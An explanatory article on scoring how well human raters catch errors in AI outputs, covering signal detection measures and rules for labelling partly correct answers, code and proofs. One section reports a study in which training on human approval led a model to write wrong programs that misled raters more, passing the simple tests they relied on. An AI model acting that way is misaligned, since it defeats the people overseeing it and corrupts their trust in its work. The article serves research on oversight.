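# Scoring partly correct AI outputs when measuring how well human raters catch errors

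## How rater approval is measured, and why partly correct outputs are a problem

Signal detection analysis measures how well an observer tells two kinds of thing apart, separately from the observer's general tendency to give one answer rather than the other. It was first used to judge how well electronic receivers pick radio signals out of noise, according to *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000). Psychologists extended it to human perception in the 1950s, and its uses now include medical diagnosis, lie detection and factory inspection. AI researchers apply it to raters, who read an answer, program or argument produced by an AI model and then approve or reject it. Developers use these judgements to train models and to check finished ones, so they need to know why raters approve outputs that contain errors. A rater may be unable to see the errors, or may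 have doubts but be reluctant to reject the output.

These explanations are easy to confuse in factory inspection, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, this usually happens because inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, so a remedy for tired eyes would usually fail.

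### Two kinds of output, two decisions

The analysis assumes that every output is either correct or incorrect and that the rater either approves or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The signal is what the rater is looking for. Here it is always an incorrect output, just as it is a faulty item in factory inspection.

| | Rater rejects | Rater approves |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output (signal) | Hit | Miss |
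| Correct output | False alarm | Correct approval |

Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name can confuse readers when raters also reject outputs, so "correct approval" is clearer.

The hit rate, H, is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the rater rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct approvals is 1 − F, so H and F describe the rater's performance completely. Both are needed, because a rater who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill at working with AI, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion.

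### Sensitivity and bias

To estimate the rater's ability from H and F, the theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how wrong it is. Incorrect outputs seem worse on average, but the impressions overlap because some errors are hard to spot and some true statements sound odd. The rater rejects any output that seems worse than a cut-off called the criterion. The impressions can be drawn as two bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for incorrect outputs. H is the share of the area under the incorrect curve that lies beyond the criterion, and F is the same share for the correct curve.

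A stricter rater moves the criterion, which raises both H and F. H can rise while F falls only if the curves are further apart for that rater. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point where the curves cross. We calculate both from the observed rates using the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is −1.64.

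d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In a worked example from Stanislaw and Todorov, H = 0.9332 and F = 0.3085. Then z(H) is 1.50 and z(F) is −0.50, so d′ = 1.50 + 0.50 = 2.00 and c = −½(1.50 − 0.50) = −0.50. The peaks are two standard deviations apart, and the criterion is half a standard deviation to the rejecting side of neutral. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell incorrect outputs from correct ones. The value of c is positive when the rater leans toward approving and negative when the rater leans toward rejecting.

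Real raters can be much worse at telling correct outputs from faulty ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, human experts checked the system's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. Counting low agreement as rejection, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of correct outputs. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which means the experts could tell the difference moderately well and leaned clearly towards approval. Someone who saw only the 44 per cent might blame the missed errors entirely on poor judgement, when the lean towards approval also contributed.

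Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, hides the same distinction. Suppose three raters each see equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs and judge 70 per cent of them correctly. The first has H = 0.50 and F = 0.10, the second H = 0.90 and F = 0.50, and the third H = 0.70 and F = 0.30. The first two have the same sensitivity, 1.28, but opposite biases, +0.64 and −0.64. The third has no bias and a lower sensitivity, 1.05. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for splitting the score when AI models do the checking. The researchers lengthened the explanation of how a recommendation was reached, without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Their AI overseers still caught practically every error, but one went from wrongly rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to 96 per cent.

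Bias in this sense can be appropriate, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule for finding it. If nine outputs in ten are correct and all the stakes are equal, the rater does best by rejecting an output only when their impression of it is at least nine times as likely to come from an incorrect output as from a correct one. A rater who follows this rule will have a positive c.

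When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the totals of incorrect and correct outputs, before dividing. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, found this correction less biased than its main rival. d′ is independent of bias only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide. This can be tested with graded ratings but not with approve-or-reject decisions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the curves to language models' confidence in their own answers and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. The curves for raters are likely to be unequally wide too if a study's incorrect outputs range from small slips to complete nonsense, because raters' impressions of those outputs will probably vary more than their impressions of outputs with nothing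 wrong in them.

### The same words with other meanings

Papers on AI oversight differ in which outputs they treat as the signal. Chen and colleagues use the convention adopted here. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use the opposite convention. They treat a correct answer as the signal and acceptance as the "yes" response, so a judge that approves a wrong answer commits a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which is about people who receive AI advice, also counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.

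The reversal leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged but flips the sign of c, because it replaces H with 1 − F and F with 1 − H, and z(1 − p) = −z(p). A higher c means a greater willingness to accept under the convention used here, whereas for Cai and colleagues a lower c does. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which also reverses the scale. Anyone comparing biases across papers can check the direction of each scale by working out the sign of c for a rater who approves nearly everything.

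The phrase "false positive" causes more confusion because its meaning varies between papers. Many AI papers treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so they call the approval of a wrong output a false positive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this, and its "human false positive rate" is the miss rate, 1 − H. A reader trained in medical statistics would take it for F, which concerns a different set of outputs. In *EduPanel*, a false positive is a type of mistake planted in the AI's output for the experts to find.

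*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of answers judged correct that are in fact wrong. This sounds like the miss rate but has a different denominator. A rater with H = 0.60 and F = 0.10 has a miss rate of 40 per cent whatever the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. With 100 incorrect and 100 correct outputs, the rater approves 40 of the incorrect ones and 90 of the correct ones, so false trust is 40 out of 130, or 31 per cent. With 10 incorrect and 90 correct outputs, the rater approves 4 and 81, and false trust falls below 5 per cent because there are fewer errors to miss, even though the rater is no better at catching them.

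### Ten claims and one wrong date

Scoring a rejection as a hit or a false alarm requires a yes-or-no decision about whether the output was incorrect. This is easy in the laboratory because, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, the experimenter defines the signal, such as whether a tone sounded or whether a face appeared earlier in the session. Outside the laboratory, the boundary is often blurred. Their main example is air traffic control, where the rules count two aircraft as being in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may see a need to act on a gap of 8 miles when many aircraft are climbing and descending, but may hardly worry about a gap of 6 miles in quiet cruising traffic.

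A short factual answer makes one claim, which can usually be marked right or wrong, but a long AI output may mix correct and incorrect claims. *DECK* (2026), a classification of the false statements that language models produce, limits its experiments to short answers and notes that a longer response contains many claims of differing status. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) raises the same difficulty for scores of a model's uncertainty, and gives "Who is George Orwell?" as an example of a question that needs a long response.

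Suppose that a model answers that question in ten claims. Nine are correct, including Orwell's real name, birthplace, schooling and service in Burma, but the tenth dates the publication of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to 1948 instead of 1949. A rater approves the answer. If one wrong date makes the answer incorrect, the rater has missed an error. If the label "incorrect" requires something worse, the rater has correctly approved a good answer. A rejection would have been a hit under the first rule and a false alarm under the second. The rater's result therefore depends on the labelling rule, even when the rater's perception, knowledge and caution stay the same.

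The choice affects more than that one decision. H is a proportion of the incorrect outputs and F is a proportion of the correct ones, so relabelling an output moves it from one denominator to the other. If a study contains many answers with a single small error, relabelling them can substantially change both rates, and therefore d′ and c.

Measured error rates for models also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of models that were current in 2025, reports both the percentage of claims that were incorrect and the percentage of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. These were 12.7 and 22.0 per cent for o3, and 12.9 and 20.6 per cent for GPT-4o, so o3 was very slightly more reliable when measured by claims but less reliable when measured by responses. The two measures are not perfectly comparable because the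 second leaves out minor errors, though leaving them out is also a decision about what to call incorrect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for a ChatGPT update, also measures both claims and responses, but it counts a response if it contains any factual error.

### An invented data set

The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect on raters' scores with simple arithmetic. In this example, raters approve or reject 400 outputs of ten claims each, with one decision per output. Each output's severity level (clean, minor, major or critical) is based on its worst error.

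| Severity level | Wrong claims in each output | Outputs | Rejected | Approved | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 160 | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Minor | 1 | 120 | 36 | 84 | 30% |
| Major | 2 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Critical | 3 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| All | | 400 | 136 | 264 | 34% |

The example treats the raters as a single pool. Stanislaw and Todorov caution that pooling real data is safe only when the raters are very similar in sensitivity and bias. The example also assumes that the number of wrong claims rises with severity, but a real output might contain one disastrous error or five trivial ones.

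These raters respond to how bad an output is, since their rejection rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent down the table. It is harder to say how bad the outputs are overall, because 60 per cent of the outputs (240 of 400) contain an error, but only 10 per cent of the claims (400 of 4,000) are wrong.

Hardly anyone would call the outputs in the clean row incorrect or those in the critical row correct, but half of the outputs lie between these groups. If one wrong claim makes an output incorrect, the 36 rejections in the minor row are hits and the 84 approvals are misses. If it does not, the rejections are false alarms and the approvals are correct. How these cases are classified depends on the scoring rule, which turns a list of the errors in each output into the labels or weights that the analysis uses. Only the scoring rule changes in the calculations that follow; the raters' 136 rejections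 and 264 approvals stay the same.

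## Deciding what counts as incorrect in answers, code and arguments

Anyone who labels outputs must first decide what a rater means by approving one. A rater who approves the Orwell answer might mean that all ten claims are true, that the answer correctly tells the reader who Orwell was, or that it is good enough to use. The publication date is wrong, so the ten claims are not all true, but the answer still tells the reader who Orwell was. Whether it is good enough depends on the use. It would do for someone curious about the name, but not for an encyclopedia.

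### Matching the label to the question

Each meaning of approval needs its own instruction to raters and its own definition of an incorrect output.

| What approval asserts | Possible instruction | The output is incorrect if |
|---|---|---|
| Everything here is true | "Reject the output if any statement in it is false, however unimportant." | it contains any false claim |
| The main answer is right | "Judge only whether the output answers the question correctly. Ignore mistakes in supporting detail." | its main answer is wrong |
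| This is good enough to use | "Reject the output if you would not print it in a school encyclopedia without changes." | experts applying the same standard would refuse it |

Results are hard to interpret when raters are given one definition of "incorrect" and scored against another. Suppose raters judge whether each answer is good enough to use, but an answer is labeled incorrect if it contains any false claim. Raters who notice a wrong date, judge it harmless and approve the answer have followed their instructions, but their approvals count as misses. If raters are instead told to look for any false statement, but the labels cover only the main answer, rejecting the same answer because of the date counts as a false alarm.

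In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they tested AI models as checkers of physics solutions. They gave the checkers the same definition of an error that they had used to label the solutions.

Researchers can still rescore the same decisions under several rules to see how much the results depend on the rule. But only the rule that matches the raters' instructions measures how well they did their assigned task.

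### Overlooked errors and tolerated errors

Even when the label and the question match, an approval is not enough to tell whether the rater noticed the error. In the invented data set, raters approved 84 of the 120 outputs that contained one minor error. They may have overlooked all 84 errors, or noticed every one and thought it too small to matter. If these outputs are labelled "incorrect", the analysis records 84 misses in both cases. Raters who overlook errors might benefit from more time or expertise, while those who tolerate errors may need a clearer instruction, or no remedy if their tolerance was reasonable.

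A rater who tolerates trivial errors can also appear to miss them. Suppose a rater notices the error in 95 of 100 incorrect outputs and wrongly suspects an error in 10 of 100 correct ones. If the rater rejects all 105, H = 0.95, F = 0.10 and d′ = 2.93. If the rater instead accepts 45 of those 95 incorrect outputs because their errors seem trivial, but still rejects the 10 correct ones, H falls to 0.50 and F stays at 0.10, so d′ drops to 1.28. Bias also changes, from −0.18 to +0.64, but someone who looked only at d′ would conclude that the rater had become much worse at spotting errors.

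A few questions after each decision can separate the two explanations:

1. Did you notice anything wrong or missing, however small?
2. Where is it, and what is wrong with it?
3. If you approved the output anyway, was the problem too small to matter, outside what you had to judge, or something you were unsure about?

For the second question, raters mark any claim or passage they think is wrong. A rater who marks a real error but still approves the output has noticed the error, while one who approves it without marking anything has probably missed it. The third question distinguishes raters who tolerate an error from those who are unsure there is one. A rater who suspects an error but is not sure enough to reject the output has set a lenient criterion, which c is supposed to measure.

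Researchers should ask the questions after the rater's decision is final and should not name the error, because a rater who reads "Did you notice the wrong date?" may falsely remember noticing it. Repeated questions about errors may also make raters more suspicious of later outputs. Researchers can check for this by questioning a random half of the raters and comparing the two halves' approval rates. At the end of the session, researchers can show raters the errors they missed and ask whether any would have changed the decision.

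The review form in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) collected some of the information needed to score partly correct work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to accept proposed code changes or request revisions. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100 per cent, and how confident they were in their decision. Some of the changes were human-written ones that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these but rated about 85 per cent of them at 80 per cent or higher, so they requested revisions to some changes that they considered nearly finished. However, they were asked for their main reason only when they requested revisions, so the form did not systematically record problems that they noticed but let pass.

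Reasons are useful for rejections too, because a rater may reject an incorrect output because of a passage that is sound. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested how well AI models check mathematical proofs that experts had already examined. The average score on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points when the score also depended on whether a model had found the errors the experts had identified and explained them properly.

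### Answers

A claim in an answer can be false or merely unsupported by the documents the answer relies on. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, labelled the two properties separately in answers to queries from a commercial search engine. One annotator judged whether each sentence was faithful to the documents, and another then used web searches and reference works to judge whether it was factually correct. A sentence may be true although the documents do not support it, or false because it faithfully repeats an outdated document.

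Their example also concerns *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The question is when Orwell wrote the novel, and the answer given is 1949, which the supporting document correctly lists as the publication date. Ma and colleagues label the answer incorrect because Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

A study that labels answers by whether their claims are true must let raters look beyond the supplied documents. Otherwise they have no fair chance of catching a false claim that those documents seem to support. If the study is meant to measure whether raters can check an answer against its sources, it should instead label answers by whether the sources support their claims, and tell raters that this is the standard. A true but unsupported claim then makes the output incorrect, so rejecting it counts as a hit, whereas the same rejection would be a false alarm if the labels were based on truth.

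Whether a claim is the main one or a detail depends on the question. In Ma and colleagues' example the wrong year is the whole answer, but in the ten-claim answer to "Who is George Orwell?" a wrong year is one detail among many. Broad questions have no single obvious main claim, so the researchers should write one down before they see any ratings. For the Orwell question, it might be that he was an English writer best known for *Animal Farm* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An answer that got his school wrong would still be correct by that definition, but one that called him a painter would not.

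An answer can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose someone asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The answer truthfully states that most people who combine them report no problems, but leaves out a known risk of liver damage. To label such an answer incorrect, researchers need to record the false conclusion a reader would probably draw, and tell raters to judge the overall impression as well as the individual statements.

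Omissions are harder to label because nearly every answer leaves out something true. The researchers can list in advance what an adequate answer must contain, and count an omission as an error only if the missing item is on the list. For the medicine, the list would include the risk of liver damage. Raters need to know that completeness matters and have somewhere to report a missing item, since there is no passage to mark.

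### Code

A program is usually labelled correct if it passes every test and incorrect if it fails any. A computer can run the tests, so this rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes two earlier studies of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems for which AI systems write patches, or code changes. In one study, 12.75 per cent of the patches from an early GPT-4 system passed the tests but were incorrect. In the other, an average of 7.8 per cent of the passing patches from three systems were incorrect. If a rater rejects a passing program because of a defect the tests do not cover, a study that relies on those tests will record a false alarm.

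Tests can also fail good code. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a similar benchmark, engineers reviewed 200 tasks with suspected faults. They removed 73 because of problems in the tests or the software that ran them, including 32 with insufficient tests. They corrected another 25 because the tests required behaviour that the instructions did not mention. A rater who approved code that did everything in such instructions could be marked as missing an error. The engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to program it. Raters also need to see every requirement that the label depends on.

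The share of tests passed is a finer measure than pass or fail, but it depends on the tests as much as on the program. If 20 of 34 tests repeat the same easy case, a program that handles only that case scores 59 per cent. A program may also fail every test because of a single misplaced character, or pass them all despite a serious security hole.

Code that works may still be unfit to merge into a project's main code. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their refusals of human-written patches. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the rate may be quite different for current systems. The recorded reasons for refusal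 are more useful here. Some patches did not properly solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a defect. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A rater who approved one of those would be right that the code worked but wrong that it should be merged.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to define precisely when a patch is fit to merge. Their company, Cognition, sells AI coding tools and built the benchmark with maintainers of open-source projects. For each task, the maintainers list two kinds of criteria. Failing a "blocker" would stop them from merging a patch, while failing a "non-blocker" affects quality but would not necessarily stop them. A patch passes if it meets every blocker. It also gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any blocker.

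In one task, the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but a later change to the function could separate the first line from the others. The maintainer's list classed this as a blocker. Every task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) similarly includes a reference patch that fixes the fault but breaks a stated engineering requirement.

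Studies can also mean different things by fitness to merge. Lu and colleagues include the quality of the AI's own tests among their criteria, whereas METR told its maintainers to ignore testing requirements. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) excludes test coverage from its quality scores and judges separately whether the code does what the user asked. It scores clarity, design and fit with the project from 0 to 2, where 0 means a problem serious enough to block a merge.

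Real merge decisions may be unreliable labels for correctness because they record acceptance, which may rest on little evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to fix performance problems. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and in most of the merged fixes the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix worked. Lu and colleagues guard against this by requiring the AI's tests to fail on the original code.

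### Arguments and proofs

An argument can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately in 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions. They found 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but an error in the reasoning. So 83 solutions are incorrect if only the answer matters, and 107 are incorrect if the reasoning must also be sound. Someone who needs a number might reasonably approve the 24 with flawed reasoning, but the conclusion of a proof is usually given in advance, so a proof has to be judged on its reasoning.

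Other arguments reach a wrong conclusion by mostly sound reasoning. They are incorrect whether approval requires everything to be true or only the main answer to be right, so only a graded scale can give them credit. The grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to prove theorems, allow partial credit for correct intermediate reasoning when the final answer is wrong.

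Graders who score each step must also decide how to count steps that follow from a mistake. Suppose step 3 of a ten-step solution contains an arithmetic slip, and the other seven steps apply the right methods to the wrong number. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) would count all eight steps as incorrect, because it rejects any step derived from an earlier mistake. A teacher who allows for "error carried forward" would count only one. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instead tells the checker to skip steps that depend on the mistake but keep checking independent parts, such as a separate case. Grading steps can give very different results from grading whole solutions. In the *Hard2Verify* data, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

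Proofs often contain gaps that their authors could easily fill. Kong and colleagues distinguish fatal errors, which prevent the proof from establishing its conclusion, from recoverable errors, which a small correction or extra justification would fix. A practical test from *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) classes a gap as a slip if the proof's earlier steps contain what is needed to fill it, and as a fallacy if filling it would take ideas from outside the proof.

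Researchers also disagree about whether to count plausible claims that lack justification as incorrect. Yeadon and colleagues do not label a claim false just because its justification is incomplete. Kong and colleagues accept a claim only if the proof justifies it sufficiently, and Pandit and colleagues are similarly strict. The stricter rule suits proofs, where the task is to justify the conclusion, but under it many ordinary explanations would count as incorrect.

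Some studies record only the first wrong step, which saves experts from checking everything that follows. Which step that is depends on how a study defines "wrong". One proof in Kong and colleagues' collection is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 confuses two sign conventions, which is easy to fix, but step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, which invalidates the argument. Yeadon and colleagues look for the earliest step that commits to a false claim, which would be step 5. *FaithSieve* (2026) looks for the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable, which is arguably step 9. Kong and colleagues record both steps, because a checker who stops at the first slip may never reach the error that invalidates the proof.

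Solvers sometimes also correct themselves. *InT* (2026), a paper on helping models learn from their mistakes, counts an error as critical only if the solver does not later correct or dispute it. Yeadon and colleagues do not penalise a solver for trying an approach and abandoning it, but they count any false claim made along the way. If a solver makes a false claim and later corrects it, a rater who approves the solution has missed an error under Yeadon and colleagues' definition but not under the one in *InT*.

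Many graders use a scale instead of a single yes-or-no label. *PACE* (2026), a study of an AI agent for mathematical research, uses whole numbers from 0 to 7. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, uses fractions from 0 to 1, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses four verbal grades. The referees in Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, a 2026 test of AI systems on ten research problems, gave verdicts like those of a mathematics journal.

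| Scheme | Complete and correct | Minor or repairable flaw | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PACE* | 7 | 5–6 | 3–4 |
| *QEDBENCH* | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* | correct | almost | partial |
| Harvard CMSA | essentially flawless | minor revisions | major revisions |

The categories in *PACE* and *QEDBENCH* are only roughly equivalent. *PACE* gives about half marks to a proof with an essential part unresolved, whereas *QEDBENCH* gives a quarter of the marks for a fundamental logical failure. *QEDBENCH* gives 0.9 for oversights in the writing, but a 5 or 6 in *PACE* can cover gaps in the mathematics.

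A scale still needs a dividing line before anyone can count hits and false alarms. Scientific American reported that the First Proof team accepted proofs with small flaws that looked simple to fix, though some answers fell close to the line. The grade could also combine different kinds of flaw. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, referees asked for minor revisions because of either mathematical errors or inadequate citations. If raters judge only whether the mathematics is right, the label should not depend on the citations.

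Kong and colleagues' benchmark mixes two standards. Their guide for annotators states that recoverable errors do not necessarily make a proof invalid, but their scoring instructions count a proof as correct only if it has no errors, recoverable or not. The scorer also infers a checker's verdict mainly from the errors the checker lists, so a checker that lists a substantive but repairable problem counts as rejecting the proof, even if it would have accepted the argument as a whole.

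### An early case: misleading programs and answers

Wen and colleagues had to make several of these choices in 2024, when they studied whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They compared a model's outputs before and after that training on programming problems and questions about long passages. Raters had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They had three minutes for each question and saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it.

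A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, about 34 on average. An answer counted as correct if the model chose the right option, even if its argument included, for example, an invented statistic. This label suited the study because raters had to say which option was right and how sure they were, but it would not suit a study of whether people notice invented evidence.

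The raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and only confidence above 50 per cent counted as approval. A rater who chose 50 per cent, or "unsure", therefore counted as disagreeing with the model. This scored as a hit when the program was wrong and as a false alarm when it was right. Payments discouraged this choice. For programs, raters earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence but only $2 for "unsure".

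The raters' miss rate on wrong programs was 29.6 per cent before the model's training and 47.9 per cent afterwards. Wen and colleagues calculated both figures only from problems that both versions of the model had got wrong, so that neither version had easier problems. But two wrong programs for the same problem can differ greatly in how wrong they are. In one published pair, the program written before training passed 58.3 per cent of the tests and the one written afterwards passed 26.8 per cent, yet both counted as "incorrect". The worse program was harder to read and passed all the tests that the rater wrote, whereas the better one was clearly structured, so raters could easily find the fault.

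That pair suggests that the trained model's programs were more misleading without being closer to correct, but it is only one example. In another published pair, the program written before training passed none of the tests and the one written afterwards passed 26.8 per cent. The training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Some of the later programs may therefore have failed only on unusual cases, while others may have been mostly wrong, and the two miss rates would be the same whatever the mix.

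Researchers also cannot tell from the all-tests label whether raters overlooked the faults or tolerated them. Tolerance seems unlikely to explain much of the result, since the raters had to say whether the code was correct and earned more when their judgement matched the label. They also gave written reasons for their judgements, which Wen and colleagues used to study how the programs had misled them. But the miss rates do not show how many approved programs had a single fault in a rare case and how many would have failed in ordinary use. Researchers would need a list of each program's faults, made without reference to the raters' decisions, to separate the two.

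## Recording the errors in each output

An error record lists every error in an output, with its location, type and severity. Researchers can apply any scoring rule to a finished record, whereas a label of "correct" or "incorrect" reflects only the rule used to assign it.

A record that omits some of the errors also limits which scoring rules can be used. Yeadon and colleagues label only the first false claim in a solution. In one of their examples, step 2 gives the height of a fall as 2R, although the problem gives it as R, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final answer. From the label, "step 2", a reader can't tell how many errors the solution contains or which one made the final answer wrong.

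The annotators who compile the record should not know what the raters decided. If they know, they may search harder for errors in an output that a rater rejected, and find some they would have overlooked in an approved output. Raters would then seem better at catching errors than they are.

### Compiling the record

1. Split the output into claims, the smallest parts that can be right or wrong by themselves.
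2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. Replace "it" or "the book" with a name, and add any date or condition that the surrounding text supplies.
3. Check each claim against sources chosen in advance. Mark it true, false or unsettled, and note the date and the passage that decided the matter.
4. For each false claim, note which words are wrong, the kind of error and its severity.
5. If the error follows from an earlier one, note which.
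6. Compare the output with the list of things an adequate answer must contain, and record anything vital that is missing.
7. Have at least two annotators work independently, and ask someone else to settle their disagreements, still without seeing the raters' decisions.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, followed a similar procedure for 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. Three annotators judged each claim using web pages from approved sources, such as government sites and newspapers. They noted the passage they relied on, marked the wrong words in false claims, and recorded whether each claim answered the question directly. Fixed rules combined the three judgements on truth for 98 per cent of the claims, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

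The date of checking matters because the answers to 46 per cent of their questions could change. The "unsettled" category is also necessary because the annotators could not find enough evidence to decide on 29 per cent of the claims. Researchers can leave unsettled claims out of the analysis, or score them first as true and then as false to see whether the results change.

This work is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, and at that price the 4,000 claims in the invented data set would cost $30,000. But researchers pay only once, no matter how many scoring rules they try.

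Each severity level needs a written definition that fits the raters' instructions. For factual answers, a minor error might be one that leaves the main answer intact, while a major error makes part of the main answer wrong or missing. A critical error makes the whole main answer wrong or could lead a reader to serious harm.

Suppose someone asks, "Who was George Orwell, and what did he write?" and a model gives this invented answer:

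> George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair, an English writer who went to school at Harrow. His novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* came out in 1948. He died in 1950, two years after it appeared.

The researchers have decided in advance that an adequate answer must mention both *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm*. The record might look like this:

| Claim | Finding | Wrong words | Kind | Severity | Follows from |
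|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair | True | | | | |
| 2. Orwell was an English writer | True | | | | |
| 3. Orwell went to school at Harrow | False: he went to Eton | "Harrow" | Wrong name | Minor | |
| 4. Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | True | | | | |
| 5. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* came out in 1948 | False: it came out in 1949 | "1948" | Wrong date | Minor | |
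| 6. Orwell died in 1950 | True | | | | |
| 7. Orwell died two years after *Nineteen Eighty-Four* came out | False: he died about seven months after | "two years" | Wrong interval | Minor | Claim 5 |
| Missing: *Animal Farm* | Required item absent | | Omission | Major | |

A full record would also give the source passages and dates of checking. If any false claim makes an output incorrect, this one is incorrect. If only the main answer counts, it is incorrect when raters have to judge completeness and correct when they do not. Its severity level is major because of the omission, and three of its seven claims are false. Researchers could not work out any of this from a record that said only "incorrect".

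### Splitting text into claims

Many current methods for splitting text derive from FActScore, a 2023 measure of the accuracy of AI-written biographies. It splits each biography into short factual statements and reports the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports. VeriScore, a 2024 successor, extracts only verifiable statements. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts claims the same way, but also measures how many of the relevant facts an answer covers, giving more weight to the important ones.

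Splitting has no natural end point, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but an annotator could also extract "California exists". Each obvious truth added lowers the error rate. *Core* (2024) found that measures of this type often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. A practical rule is to stop splitting when no informed reader would dispute one part of a claim while accepting the rest.

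The number of claims in a text can vary greatly with the method used to split it. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several methods to the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5. Yet the share of claims that had support was 33.0 per cent for both the methods at these extremes, and between 33.0 and 35.3 per cent for all the methods that prompted a language model to split the text. Only a method based on grammatical analysis gave a very different figure, 24.1 per cent, and it produced some claims that the biographies had not made, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

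So the choice of method affects the number of errors much more than it affects the average error rate, at least for biographies. It can still change the rate for a single output. An annotator who treated claims 6 and 7 in the Orwell answer as one claim would find three false claims out of six, or 50 per cent instead of 43.

Even the same method can produce different lists of claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. When two of the researchers examined 300 of the extracted items, they agreed that 24 were not claims. Someone should check and correct the list before annotators judge which claims are true, and researchers should use the same list for every rater.

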